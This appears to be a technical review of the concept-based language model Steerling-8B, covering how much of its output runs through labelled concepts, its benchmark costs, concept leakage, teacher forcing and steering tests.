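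Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text. Even with a high AUC, a detector can produce many false alarms when a concept is rare.

### How much of the output runs through concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share of an output score by dividing the sum of the absolute values of the known and discovered totals by that same sum plus the absolute value of the residual. In the "Ottawa" example, the share is 5.09/5.50, or 93%, and keeping only the top three known concepts lowers it to 87%. Steerling-8B's average share was 85.1% after the main training run, 87.6% after mid-training and 89.3% after training to follow instructions.

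These figures combine known and discovered concepts, so the share from concepts with human-given labels is lower. A high share also doesn't mean that the concepts determine which token scores highest. Suppose the concepts add 10 to the scores of both "Ottawa" and "Toronto", and the residual adds 1 to "Ottawa" only. The concepts account for 91% of the score for "Ottawa", but the difference between the two scores comes entirely from the residual.

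Removing the residual is a more direct test. Madsen and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without it. Without the residual, the concepts' share was 100% by definition, but the model's predictions were clearly worse throughout training, which is why Steerling-8B has a residual. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four continuations, accuracy levelled off at about 31% without the residual and 36% with it, compared with 25% for guessing.

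Guide Labs found a milder effect when it removed the residual from the finished 8B model, with only small changes on several benchmarks. It had trained that model with parts of the residual missing. Multiple-choice benchmarks may also be less sensitive to the removal than the training loss, because the model only has to rank a few answers correctly, while the loss depends on the probability of every token.

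### The cost in benchmark scores

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation, had averages from 48.2% to 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%. The gap was larger after instruction training. On a different set of six benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6%, while five comparable models had a mean of 45.4%.

This comparison cannot isolate how much the concepts reduce performance, because the models also differ in data, computation and design. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained smaller models with and without the concept module on the same data, using both diffusion and ordinary left-to-right prediction. They conclude that the module reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. One reason is that the list of concepts stays the same size while the rest of the model grows. The module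 makes up about 89% of the parameters in their smallest model, but 4% in Steerling-8B.

The largest of these smaller models used about 1/250 of Steerling-8B's training computation, so the estimate of how much concepts worsen performance at 8 billion parameters is an extrapolation. A formula fitted to the small concept models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is fairly close, but it only tests how concept models scale, not how an 8B model without concepts would have done.

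### Other information in the concept channels

A model trained to match concept labels may still encode other information in its concept activations. Labels are yes or no, but activations can take any value between 0 and 1. For example, "legal language" could be at 0.90 before "contract" and 0.95 before "court", which would signal the next word with hardly any effect on the concept loss. Madsen and colleagues call this concept leakage. In their example, a "sports" concept also encodes gender. The calculated contribution of "sports" would still be correct, but the concept's name would be misleading.

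Their main defence is teacher forcing. At some training steps, the program replaces the model's own k̂ with the sum of the embeddings of the labelled concepts, all at full strength. Small differences in activation cannot carry information at those steps, because the labels are the same for every token in the chunk. The program did this at every step early in the main run and at half of the steps after that.

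Madsen and colleagues compared this schedule with one that reduced teacher forcing to zero, using 1.5-billion-parameter models. A language model rated how well the words favoured by each embedding matched the concept's name, from 1 to 5. The average rating reached about 3.7 with the first schedule but stalled near 2.6 with the second.

Teacher forcing cannot be used on new text, which has no labels, so it was phased out during mid-training. After that, the model could again adapt its activations to improve its predictions. The ratings barely changed, from 3.73 before mid-training to 3.77 after, but they depend only on the embeddings, so they would not reflect information hidden in the strength of an activation.

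The other defence is an independence loss, which penalizes correlations between k̂ and û. It is better suited to preventing duplication than leakage. For this loss, training holds k̂ fixed and adjusts only the discovered concepts. If "sports" encodes gender, the loss discourages the discovered concepts from encoding gender too, which could leave "sports" as the main concept that encodes it. The loss also measures only linear relationships, and two quantities can be uncorrelated even when one determines the other.

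The loss stayed low for most of the main run, then rose sharply in the last third. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to heavier masking and the model's growing reliance on its own activations. Mid-training, which added a similar penalty for the residual, reduced the loss from 1.91 to 1.55. After instruction training it rose to 2.86, so the known and discovered concepts overlapped most in the version meant for users.

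A more direct test for leakage would be to check whether a probe can predict gender from the activation of "sports" in texts that all have the "sports" label. Madsen and colleagues' four measures of interpretability do not include such a test.

The researchers tested whether the concept embeddings have the effects their names suggest by adding one concept's direction to the activation vectors while the model wrote. After the main training run, about a third of concepts never became active, however strongly the direction was added. The researchers then used short phases of mid-training to teach the model to activate an added concept and favour related words. With this training, the average presence of the chosen concept in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 0.03 for text written without steering. Because the model was trained on this task, its response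 is weak evidence about how it uses the same concepts without steering.
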